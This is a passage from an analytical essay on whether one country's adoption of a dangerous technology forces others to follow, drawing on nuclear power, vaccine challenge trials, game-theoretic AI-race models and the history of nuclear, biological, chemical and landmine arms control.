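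China, meanwhile, has become the main builder of nuclear reactors. Its construction costs halved by the early 2000s and then stayed largely stable, as Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* They credit domestic supply chains, steady regulation and state support. China now has 64 operable reactors and 37 under construction, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. Over the past decade, 94 per cent of the reactors that started construction worldwide were of Chinese or Russian design, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

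Some country was always willing, so the first premise is true in this case. Any worldwide ban on reactors would have needed the consent of France, Russia and China. But Hanson is right that refusal spread widely. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 17.5 per cent in 1996 to 9 per cent, as Brinkman (2025) reports in *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025 Nuclear energy worldwide in decline*, a summary for an anti-nuclear group.

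Opinion now seems to be turning in favor of nuclear power in many countries at once, and 38 have endorsed a goal of tripling the world's nuclear capacity, according to the trade magazine OGN. This fits Hanson's observation that policy "has varied far more across time than across space". A shared norm can help a ban by holding back nearly every country for decades, but when the norm weakens, it may weaken in all of them together.

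### Infecting volunteers with COVID-19

Human challenge trials are in one respect a better test of willingness, because far more countries could run one than design a reactor. Researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for some of them to catch the disease. Heninger's second case study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Vaccine Challenge Trials* (2023), estimates that such trials could have made COVID-19 vaccines available two months earlier, which might have been worth trillions of dollars worldwide. An advocacy group found 38,000 people in 166 countries who wanted to volunteer, but no country ran a trial in time to speed up the first vaccines.

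AI Impacts attributes this mainly to the incentives of the ethics boards that review medical research. A board may become infamous if it approves a study that goes wrong, but it gets little credit for a discovery, and nobody holds it accountable for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented. Boards in many countries face much the same incentives, so they could all refuse without any worldwide consensus among elites.

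Hanson wrote that authorities everywhere had rejected these trials, but Britain soon allowed one. A specialist committee approved the world's first COVID-19 challenge study on 16 February 2021, according to the Health Research Authority's *COVID-19 human challenge studies* (2022). Researchers put the virus into the noses of 36 volunteers, of whom 18 became infected, and all 36 finished the study healthy. Singapore later became the first country outside Britain to run one, according to the Inquirer's *Singapore Covid-19*. The trial's registry entry, copied in BiotechHunter's *Singapore SARS-CoV-2 Human Challenge Study*, gives a start date of August 2024.

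As the one-country argument predicts, one country, Britain, was willing. But it approved its study in the same week that it reached its target of offering a first vaccine dose to 15 million people, according to the Royal Free Hospital, where the study took place. By then, the study could no longer make the first vaccines available sooner. Britain was not defying international guidance either, since the committee that reviewed the study trained with guidance from the World Health Organization, which later cited the review as good practice.

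There were also reasons to refuse besides conformity. Doctors had no reliable treatment to give a volunteer who became seriously ill. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* reports that some experts thought the trials unnecessary, because the disease was so common that ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 participants per vaccine worked quickly.

The estimate of two months saved is also doubtful because it assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020. AI Impacts itself says preparation takes at least eight months, so they would have had to start in late 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. Countries may have given up much less than the estimate implies.

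The case shows that many countries can hold back together for about a year. That was enough because the main benefit of the trials was short-lived, but governments have much longer to change their minds about a technology that stays useful for decades.

### Other technologies that countries held back

Both cases appear in a longer list by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, set out to refute the idea that slowing a valuable technology would be radical or unheard of. The list covers technologies whose research or use Grace thinks is drastically slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. It includes:

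- medical research, such as strep A vaccines, whose human trials US regulators banned from the 1970s to the 2000s although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide
- nuclear energy and fracking
- genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread an altered gene through a wild population) and some early recombinant DNA experiments
- nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons
- human cloning and the genetic modification of humans
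- new recreational drugs
- geoengineering
- much of the scientific study of human beings.

Grace argues that this restraint seldom needed a world government or even a treaty. Many people find Victorian clothes beautiful, for example, but almost nobody wears them in the street because it would look odd. Countries with quite different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies. Grace also doubts that economic incentives are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

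In Grace's view, a technology that would clearly ruin whoever built it needs no ban, only good information. For less certain dangers, Grace describes a game between two countries. A country that builds the technology loses one unit. If either country builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units. If the world survives and only one has built, the builder takes ten units from the other. When the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent, a country that builds alone expects to lose one unit, so it does better to hold back if its rival does. But if the rival builds, a country expects to lose ten units by holding back and six by building. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do.

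With these payoffs, that holds whenever the chance of catastrophe is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent neither country should build, and below 45 per cent both should, whatever the other does. Governments that agreed the danger was high could therefore hold back if they reassured each other that neither would build. The unilateralist's curse is a problem here too, because a government that wrongly put the danger at 20 per cent would build regardless.

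The list is weaker evidence against the first premise than it looks, because much of it consists of technologies that some countries restricted and others used. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a later catalogue of such cases, marks nuclear power, fracking and genetically modified crops as rejected only in some countries. One willing country is enough to make the premise true, so the cases that count against it are those in which every capable country held back.

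Geoengineering is close to a real version of the twenty-nation example. Heninger's research, summarised in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at only $1 billion to $10 billion. So far, no government able to do it has been optimistic enough to go ahead. Opposition from climate scientists and activists held back even small experiments. But the taboo on research weakened after the editor of a major climate journal broke it, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

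A more serious objection is that most of these technologies, like cloning in Barnett and colleagues' account, offered no country a decisive advantage over its rivals. With geoengineering, for example, the whole world would benefit from cooler weather, but the country that released the particles would pay for them and take the blame for any harm. Grace concedes that some of the weapons on the list may not be useful. AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt its own three case studies to be that it is unclear who could have captured the gains. It expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. If so, a government that held back from advanced AI would forgo a larger benefit to itself than most governments did with the technologies on Grace's list.

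## When one country adopts a technology, must the others follow?

The third premise of the one-country argument is that if one government wants a dangerous technology and can build it, other countries will feel the effects through competitive pressure, copying, or harm that crosses their borders. People who make the argument often don't distinguish between these routes, but they call for different remedies, and a technology can affect other countries through one without the others.

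### Pressure, copying and harm

A rival's nuclear missiles put competitive pressure on a country that cannot build its own. That pressure can ease if both sides agree to hold back, an ally offers protection, or the country that is ahead shares its gains.

A technology can spread between countries even when they aren't rivals. A country doesn't fall behind its neighbours because it lacks a new recreational drug, but chemists can still share the recipe. An agreement between rival powers does little to stop this, because the people copying the drug are often private citizens breaking their own country's law. Governments instead have to keep the ingredients scarce, keep the knowledge secret, or police users at home.

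A technology can harm other countries even when nobody copies it and no rival gains from it. If one of the twenty nations in the geoengineering example released particles, the others might want to stop it, protect their harvests or demand compensation, but they would have no reason to release particles of their own. Of the three routes, only competitive pressure gives a government a reason to adopt a technology that it would rather nobody had.

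Advanced AI involves all three. It could strengthen a rival's army, people can copy published models, and the harm from a system that escaped human control would not be confined to one country. The remedies can also work against each other. Keeping chips and models from a rival slows copying but widens the gap that worries the rival. Sharing them narrows the gap but gives more people access to dangerous tools.

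### A game between two countries

A simple game shows when competitive pressure forces a country to race. Two countries each decide whether to show restraint or race. If both show restraint, each gets 3. A country that races alone gets 5 and leaves its rival with 0. If both race, each gets 1, because both bear the costs of racing and neither gains an advantage. A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 20. These numbers are invented. The table gives one country's expected payoff under three assumptions about the risk of disaster.

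| Risk of disaster | Both restrain | It races alone | It restrains, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 15% if anyone races | 3 | 2 | −3 | −2 |
| 20% if one races, 30% if both do | 3 | 1 | −4 | −5 |

With no risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. People who say that rivals are bound to follow usually have this game in mind.

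A 15 per cent risk lowers each country's average payoff by 3 whenever anyone races. Racing against a restrained rival now yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing is still better if the rival races, so each side should do what it expects the other to do, as in Grace's game. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls it a trust dilemma and argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would be one.

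If p is the risk when anyone races and r is the chance that the rival shows restraint, restraint is the better choice when r is greater than 1/(20p − 1). At a 25 per cent risk, a country needs to be more than 25 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint. That threshold rises to 50 per cent at a 15 per cent risk and to about 71 per cent at a 12 per cent risk. At a risk of 10 per cent or below, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice.

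If the risk is 20 per cent when one country races and 30 per cent when both do, a country does best to hold back even if its rival is racing, because joining in would add to the danger. If the risk is 15 per cent either way, a country whose rival is already racing loses nothing by joining in. But if joining raises the risk by more than 5 percentage points, the country does better to stay out. A second racer might well add that much, since its own AI could go wrong and its presence might lead the other country to cut corners.

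In another version, exactly one country races. If the risk is 5 per cent with one racer and 15 per cent with two, racing alone yields 4, so each country would like to be the only racer. But if its rival is already racing, a country gets −1 by staying out and −2 by joining, so it has no reason to follow, even though the rival's adoption of the technology leaves it worse off.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a general condition that separates a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game like the stag hunt. In their model, two countries race to develop artificial general intelligence, which could do most of the mental work that people do. The first to develop it gets A, and the second gets B as the technology spreads. Each country can hurry or take more care. A careful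 country has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that hurries, and if either hurries, both lose c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, for instance, the race is a coordination game only when c exceeds 24.

In this formula, A − B measures competitive pressure and c measures harm that crosses borders. Copying, the third route, raises B because the second country gains more when the technology spreads easily. Easy copying therefore makes a ban harder to enforce but also weakens the reason to race.

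Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk, based on surveys of AI researchers. In their model, a country that pauses may still win. One case is a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched countries that know fairly well what superintelligence requires. According to the paper's formulas, a mutual pause in this case is stable if losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, a country should pause even if its rival races.

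Unequal rivals are harder to restrain than equal ones. The leader may be content to pause because it will probably win anyway, while a country that is behind sees a small chance to overtake it and keeps going. In the one-country argument, the country willing to adopt the technology could easily be one that is behind.

### More teams and more information

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between two or more teams to build the first AI. Each team has a randomly set capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

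The next table gives the risk of disaster according to their formulas, with enmity at 1 and capability ranging from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When nobody knows who is ahead, a team with four rivals has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it bears the risk of its own carelessness one time in five. But extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

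Information makes things worse in this model because a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. This is only weak support for keeping AI programmes secret, because the teams choose once and cannot make agreements or respond to each other over time. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A company that can hide new capabilities for a while can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the paper's model, two AI companies watch each other and can change speed at any time, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is moderate, either racing or restraint can be stable, and if it is high,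 only restraint is. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. This model is the better guide for countries considering a pause they could monitor.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving enmity cuts the risk of disaster for five uninformed teams from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. Enmity here is how much worse losing is than winning, relative to how much worse a disaster is than winning, so a team that comes to fear disaster more will behave as if it minded losing less.

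### Is there a race to win?

Some writers reject the idea of a race altogether. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace wrote that one side in an ordinary arms race can always hope to win, whereas with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Grace compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person sprints, reasoning that someone else might otherwise sprint less carefully.

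Grace also distinguished the interests of people who build AI from everyone else's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and money. A two-country game leaves out this difference. A government might race because influential people at home would gain, even if the country as a whole would do better to hold back.

Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that the United States and China are playing a stag hunt. They say a race needs a prize that only one side can enjoy, but one person's use of an AI model doesn't stop someone else from using it. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can run on their own machines. By cooperating, the two countries could trade profitably and avoid dangerous misunderstandings, such as one side overestimating the threat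 from the other and escalating.

The argument that other countries need not follow is persuasive for medicine or office software. It is much less persuasive for weapons, because an army's value depends on how it compares with a rival's, while a hospital's does not. The same AI model may be useful in both medicine and weapons, so governments can't easily treat civilian and military competition separately.

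Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for about twenty years, doubts that the first country with AGI would gain the lasting advantage that US policymakers fear. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, he describes a common belief among them that this country would use AGI to build still better AI and so stay ahead of everyone else. Graylin thinks this overlooks how much even a brilliant system would depend on data and on experiments that take time. The lead on AI benchmarks also often lasts only a week or two.

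Graylin also argues that China has a different goal, to get good enough AI into most of its industry. When the United States offered to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips, China turned them down to protect its own chipmakers, even though Graylin estimates that the H200 performs about twice as well as Huawei's chips. A government racing to build AGI would presumably have bought the H200s.

The refusal is better evidence than official speeches because China gave something up by refusing. But it shows only that China was not rushing, since a country preparing for a long contest would also want its own chip industry. Graylin's point about experiments is weaker for software and mathematics. AI systems can test many ideas in those fields without a laboratory, so a country might gain a large lead there first.

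Even if countries are racing, one that slows down may lose less than people fear. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the main US advantage is its AI compute, about nine times as much as China's, while its lead in research is only a few months. If so, the United States could slow its research and still keep most of its advantage.

### The military reply

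People who think rivals must race usually answer that military advantage outweighs all of this. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes and disagrees with two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might never catch up, which would make any arms control agreement very unstable. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argues that the nuclear comparison fails. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and the threat of retaliation deters both sides. But Ash thinks building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that had stopped developing AGI could not retaliate against a rival that built it in secret.

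Military advantage could change the table by making winning more valuable or losing worse. If racing alone is worth 13 instead of 5, the 15 per cent risk no longer deters the countries, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma until the risk passes 50 per cent. If racing alone is still worth 5 but being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0, the game remains a stag hunt at a 15 per cent risk. But for restraint to be the better choice, each country now needs to be 92 per cent sure that its rival is restraining itself, instead of 50 per cent.

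The forum post concentrates on the first effect. In its model, a 10 per cent risk of disaster is enough to make a mutual pause stable if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, however bad it is to lose. This is a good answer to the claim that countries are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't remove Ash's worry about secret projects, because a country that would lose everything if another cheated needs treaties and inspections that make it almost certain nobody is cheating.

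*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments care about their capability relative to a rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The model describes this motive well, but its payoff leaves out the harm a disaster would cause, so it can't show whether a large enough danger would change a government's mind.

Tan (2025) makes a stronger argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which includes the disaster and still finds that it doesn't deter anyone. Both countries would suffer the same catastrophe whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to deploy AGI first. The 15 per cent row of the table shows the same result when the rival is already racing. A country expects to lose 3 from the risk whatever it does, and racing leaves it 1 better off. Tan expects this reasoning to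 hold even after a serious accident, and instead favours making developers liable for unsafe AI or having the winner share the prize.

Tan contrasts this with Abraham and colleagues' model, in which countries choose before the race starts. In Tan's version, the race is already under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate. A country that thinks its rival might stop also has to consider that its own restraint could help remove the danger altogether. The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whether one country races or two. That is hard to reconcile with Tan's own claim that competition makes countries abandon safety testing. If it does, a country that drops out may let its rival be more careful.

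### What the leaders believe

All of these results depend on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Nobody knows either figure, so the game countries play depends on what their leaders believe, and leaders may disagree. Suppose one government puts the risk at 15 per cent whenever anyone races, while its rival puts it at 5 per cent. The rival expects 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races whatever the other government does. The worried government knows this and does best to race as well. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid. The worried government stays out only if it thinks its own entry would add enough to the danger.

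In December 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the United States should pause AI development only if China did too, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but added, "we should try". Amodei prefers a joint pause but opposes pausing alone, as a player in a stag hunt would.

The US military has made a different judgement. In its AI strategy memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, it tells commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo is about military AI, and someone could accept that judgement for battlefield software while fearing superintelligence. But a government that applied it to the most advanced AI would race to build it whatever its rivals did.

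Some influential Chinese advisers also give less weight to the danger than Amodei does. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Other Chinese experts, quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), see the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. If Chinese leaders share that view, even sincere American warnings will do little to change their estimate of the risk.

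The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which are among the systems that worry people who want a slowdown. Both sides could consider the same kind of AI dangerous and still disagree about how soon anyone will build it.

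## What happened when states tried to limit weapons?

Every model of a race depends on guessed payoffs. But governments have actually had to decide whether to limit weapons, and we know a good deal about what they gave up, what they kept and where they cheated. This section starts with nuclear weapons because Barnett and colleagues consider them the proper test.

### Kennedy's warning

In early 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In *The President's News Conference*, President Kennedy (1963) told reporters he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine now.

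Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests and describing what might happen "unless we are successful", so his figures were not exactly a failed prediction. Other officials did make firm forecasts. *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of a book on American policy, quotes a CIA memorandum from 1957. In it, the CIA correctly expected France and China to build the bomb. The agency also expected Sweden to start production around 1961, called it "almost certain" that West Germany would follow France, and thought Japan would probably try too, but none of those three ever built one.

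President Eisenhower believed that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread to more countries. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, President Johnson set up a committee on the problem. Its chairman began by noting that people in the government were asking whether further spread was inevitable. The committee concluded that the United States could stop it. Senior officials thus took a version of the one-country argument seriously but acted as if it were wrong.

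*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts about 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. One of the ten, South Africa, built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s (Wellerstein, *Proliferation, Nuclear*). The spread also slowed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the first five nuclear states appeared within about 20 years and the next five took another 40. No new country has joined them since North Korea's first test in 2006, although far more countries now have the engineers and money to build such weapons.

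Governments limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The nine that have them still had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and the number in military stockpiles had risen by roughly 130 in a year. This is a failure if the goal was a world without nuclear weapons, but the people who wrote the main treaty mostly achieved their smaller aim of keeping more countries from getting them.

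### Why so many countries stopped

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why inspectors concentrate on the production of these materials. The reactors and plants that produce them are few, large, slow and difficult to disguise. Turning the material into a weapon is a small job that a country can do quickly at a military base and pass off as testing ordinary explosives.

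The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 relies on that bottleneck. It lets the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections of their nuclear material, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. An account on the history site Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier", because its verification was poor and many of the countries that mattered stayed out. These included France and China, as well as Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had active programmes.

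In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict such sales. Export controls made the bomb slower and more expensive to build, but they did not stop the technology from spreading. Pakistan's enrichment programme used centrifuge designs that the engineer A.Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

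Allies and threats mattered at least as much. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave them less reason to want their own weapons. It also threatened countries that went ahead. In *Stopping the Bomb*, Nicholas Miller found that American sanctions ended only three of the 22 programmes that were already running. Matthew Fuhrmann argues in his review of the book that judging sanctions by this count is like judging a speed limit only by the drivers who got tickets. A government that pursues the bomb despite the threat of sanctions has usually decided that it can bear them, so most of the effect should show up in countries that never started.

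Miller finds such an effect after 1976, when new laws committed the United States to punishing countries that took certain steps towards a weapon. States that depended heavily on American trade, aid or troops became less likely to pursue one. Sanctions did work on South Korea and Taiwan, which had started before those laws existed and had not expected punishment. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, notes that the suppliers tightened their export rules in the same years, so it is hard to separate the two effects. The United States also did not always impose the punishment. It tolerated Pakistan's programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 because it wanted Pakistan's help.

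The fourth premise of the one-country argument, that other countries cannot prevent adoption, was therefore false for many countries. But Miller's explanation applies only when the country that wants the weapon needs something from the country that objects, and no country had that kind of leverage over the United States, the Soviet Union or China.

### Did one country's bomb lead to others?

If competitive pressure works as the third premise requires, each new nuclear state should have pushed its rivals to arm. The Belfer Center's *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation?* summarises Bleek's dissertation, which tested this. States whose rivals got the bomb were much more likely to explore the option, but in most cases they were no more likely to launch a programme or acquire a weapon. Bleek's explanations include the cost, the protection of nuclear-armed allies, and the fact that nuclear weapons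 are better for defending what a country has than for taking what it lacks. A neighbour's bomb is therefore easier to tolerate than a growing tank army.

Miller thinks scholars have been too quick to dismiss the idea that one country's nuclear weapons lead others to seek their own. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes him as saying that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards an arsenal after China's nuclear test. Only India built one, and Miller gives American pressure much of the credit for stopping the other three.

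Andrew Coe, reviewing Miller's book, doubts that one country's getting the bomb ever put much pressure on others to follow. By the mid-1970s six countries besides the United States had the bomb, and Washington could still stop most of the rest. Miller can answer that the bomb didn't spread further because the United States prevented it. The dispute is hard to settle with so few cases, but Miller's and Bleek's findings are more compatible than it suggests, since Miller's four countries are examples of the exploring that Bleek counted. The two explanations challenge different premises of the one-country argument. If Bleek is right, rivals mostly felt too little pressure to follow, whereas Miller's account implies that they felt it and a superpower stopped them. In that case, the result could change if the superpower lost interest.

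Coe's explanation is that two superpowers were working to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If the United States had let its friends have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own, and both would have lost influence over them. Kennedy worried, for instance, that an Israeli reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help. So the two governments cooperated for decades to keep other countries from getting the bomb, even during their own arms race. This was easier because neither had to give up any of its warheads.

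### North Korea and Iran

North Korea is the best example in support of the one-country argument. It joined the NPT in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. It is poor and isolated, and nearly every other government opposed its programme. Other countries knew what North Korea was doing but failed to stop it. Sanctions had little effect on a country that traded so little with the United States, and an attack would have risked North Korean artillery fire on Seoul.

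The argument's prediction that other countries would follow has not come true so far. Two decades after North Korea's test, neither South Korea nor Japan has built a bomb, although both could. South Korean polls regularly show majorities in favour of one, so the American alliance seems to have held the country back more than any lack of public pressure. Dalton (2026), writing in *The Washington Quarterly*, takes seriously the possibility that friends of the United States will now choose nuclear arms. He calls it "wishful thinking" that the weapons would solve their security problems, and expects more crises and arms races if they try.

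Iran may become the second country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It accepted limits and inspections in a 2015 deal, which President Trump abandoned in 2018, and the United States and Israel have since attacked nuclear sites that were under international inspection. The dispute over Iran was an important reason why the treaty's review conference ended without agreement in May 2026, the third in a row to do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Members of Iran's parliament debated withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ten days later, a committee chairman said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил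 депутат* (2026).

Bombing can delay a country's weapons program when persuasion has failed. But other governments may conclude that accepting inspectors will not protect them, and that North Korea made the safer choice by building nuclear weapons.

### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons for everyone, which makes it a closer match to a ban on a dangerous technology than the NPT. It has no inspectors. The United States had unilaterally given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat, and they prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

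In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Another defector, Ken Alibek, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. American restraint didn't influence them because they didn't believe in it, and there were no inspectors to correct them.

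This breach was about as serious as a treaty breach can be, because the violator was a superpower that had helped sponsor the convention. Yet the United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme when it found out. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its generals had never considered germs very useful as weapons, because they work slowly and can drift back onto the army that released them. The argument's first, second and fourth premises were true in this case, but the other countries still did not have to build the weapons themselves. They were also lucky, because a smallpox leak could have killed people all over the world even if no other country had copied the weapon.

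The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stricter. Members have to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Inspectors removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But the government had hidden some of its stock, and international investigators found that its air force later used sarin and chlorine against its own people. Russia had declared its stocks destroyed by 2017, but a year later its operatives used the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England. Inspectors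 have a much harder time finding a few litres that a government hides than counting the stocks it shows them.

Syria's chemical weapons did not set off a chemical arms race in the Middle East. Gas kills civilians and badly equipped rebels, but soldiers with masks and suits can fight through it, so a modern army loses little by not having it. Syria's cheating harmed Syrians, whom the Chemical Weapons Convention did not protect.

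### Lasers and landmines

In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. By then China was already offering one for sale. The United States cancelled its own programmes around that time, and both countries later joined the ban, which has no inspections. Armies still use lasers to find ranges and dazzle sensors, but none has adopted a blinding laser as regular equipment. A soldier who can see a target well enough to blind it can usually shoot it, so governments gave up very little by agreeing to the ban.

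Anti-personnel mines were a harder case because armies already owned millions of them. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning them, and members destroyed over 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. Their absence hardly troubled the members for 25 years, most of whom did not expect an invasion.

Then Russia invaded Ukraine and used mines on a huge scale to hold the ground it had taken. Five countries that border Russia left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not allow a country to withdraw during a war. This fits the third premise as Harari and Vinge describe it, because one powerful country was outside the ban and its neighbours gave it up in response. But they did so only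 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in.

### Why inspections are hard to agree

Rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, which is odd if racing costs both sides money and inspectors can catch cheats. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can always let the other side in to look. They think states refuse to do this because the inspectors would see other things as well.

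In their model one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state will keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of cheating produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an unsuccessful round. G is what the cheat gains by having the weapon instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of each round. S is the value the deal creates, which the cheat stands to lose. Suppose a round costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten, G is 60 and S is 10. The other side then needs to detect at least 44 per cent of unsuccessful rounds. If G is 90 instead, it needs to detect at least 78 per cent.

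Better inspections raise τ. If inspectors learned only whether the inspected state was cheating, the two sides could always find a level of inspection that worked, however tempting the weapon was. But inspections must also not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to break the deal and attack, or to build up its own forces using what it learned. When a weapon is easy to hide among other secrets, there may be no level of inspection that reveals enough about cheating without revealing too much else.

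Iraq shows how badly weapons inspections can fail. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but he kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted to see his palaces and question the office that had hidden the weapons, which also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as proof that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

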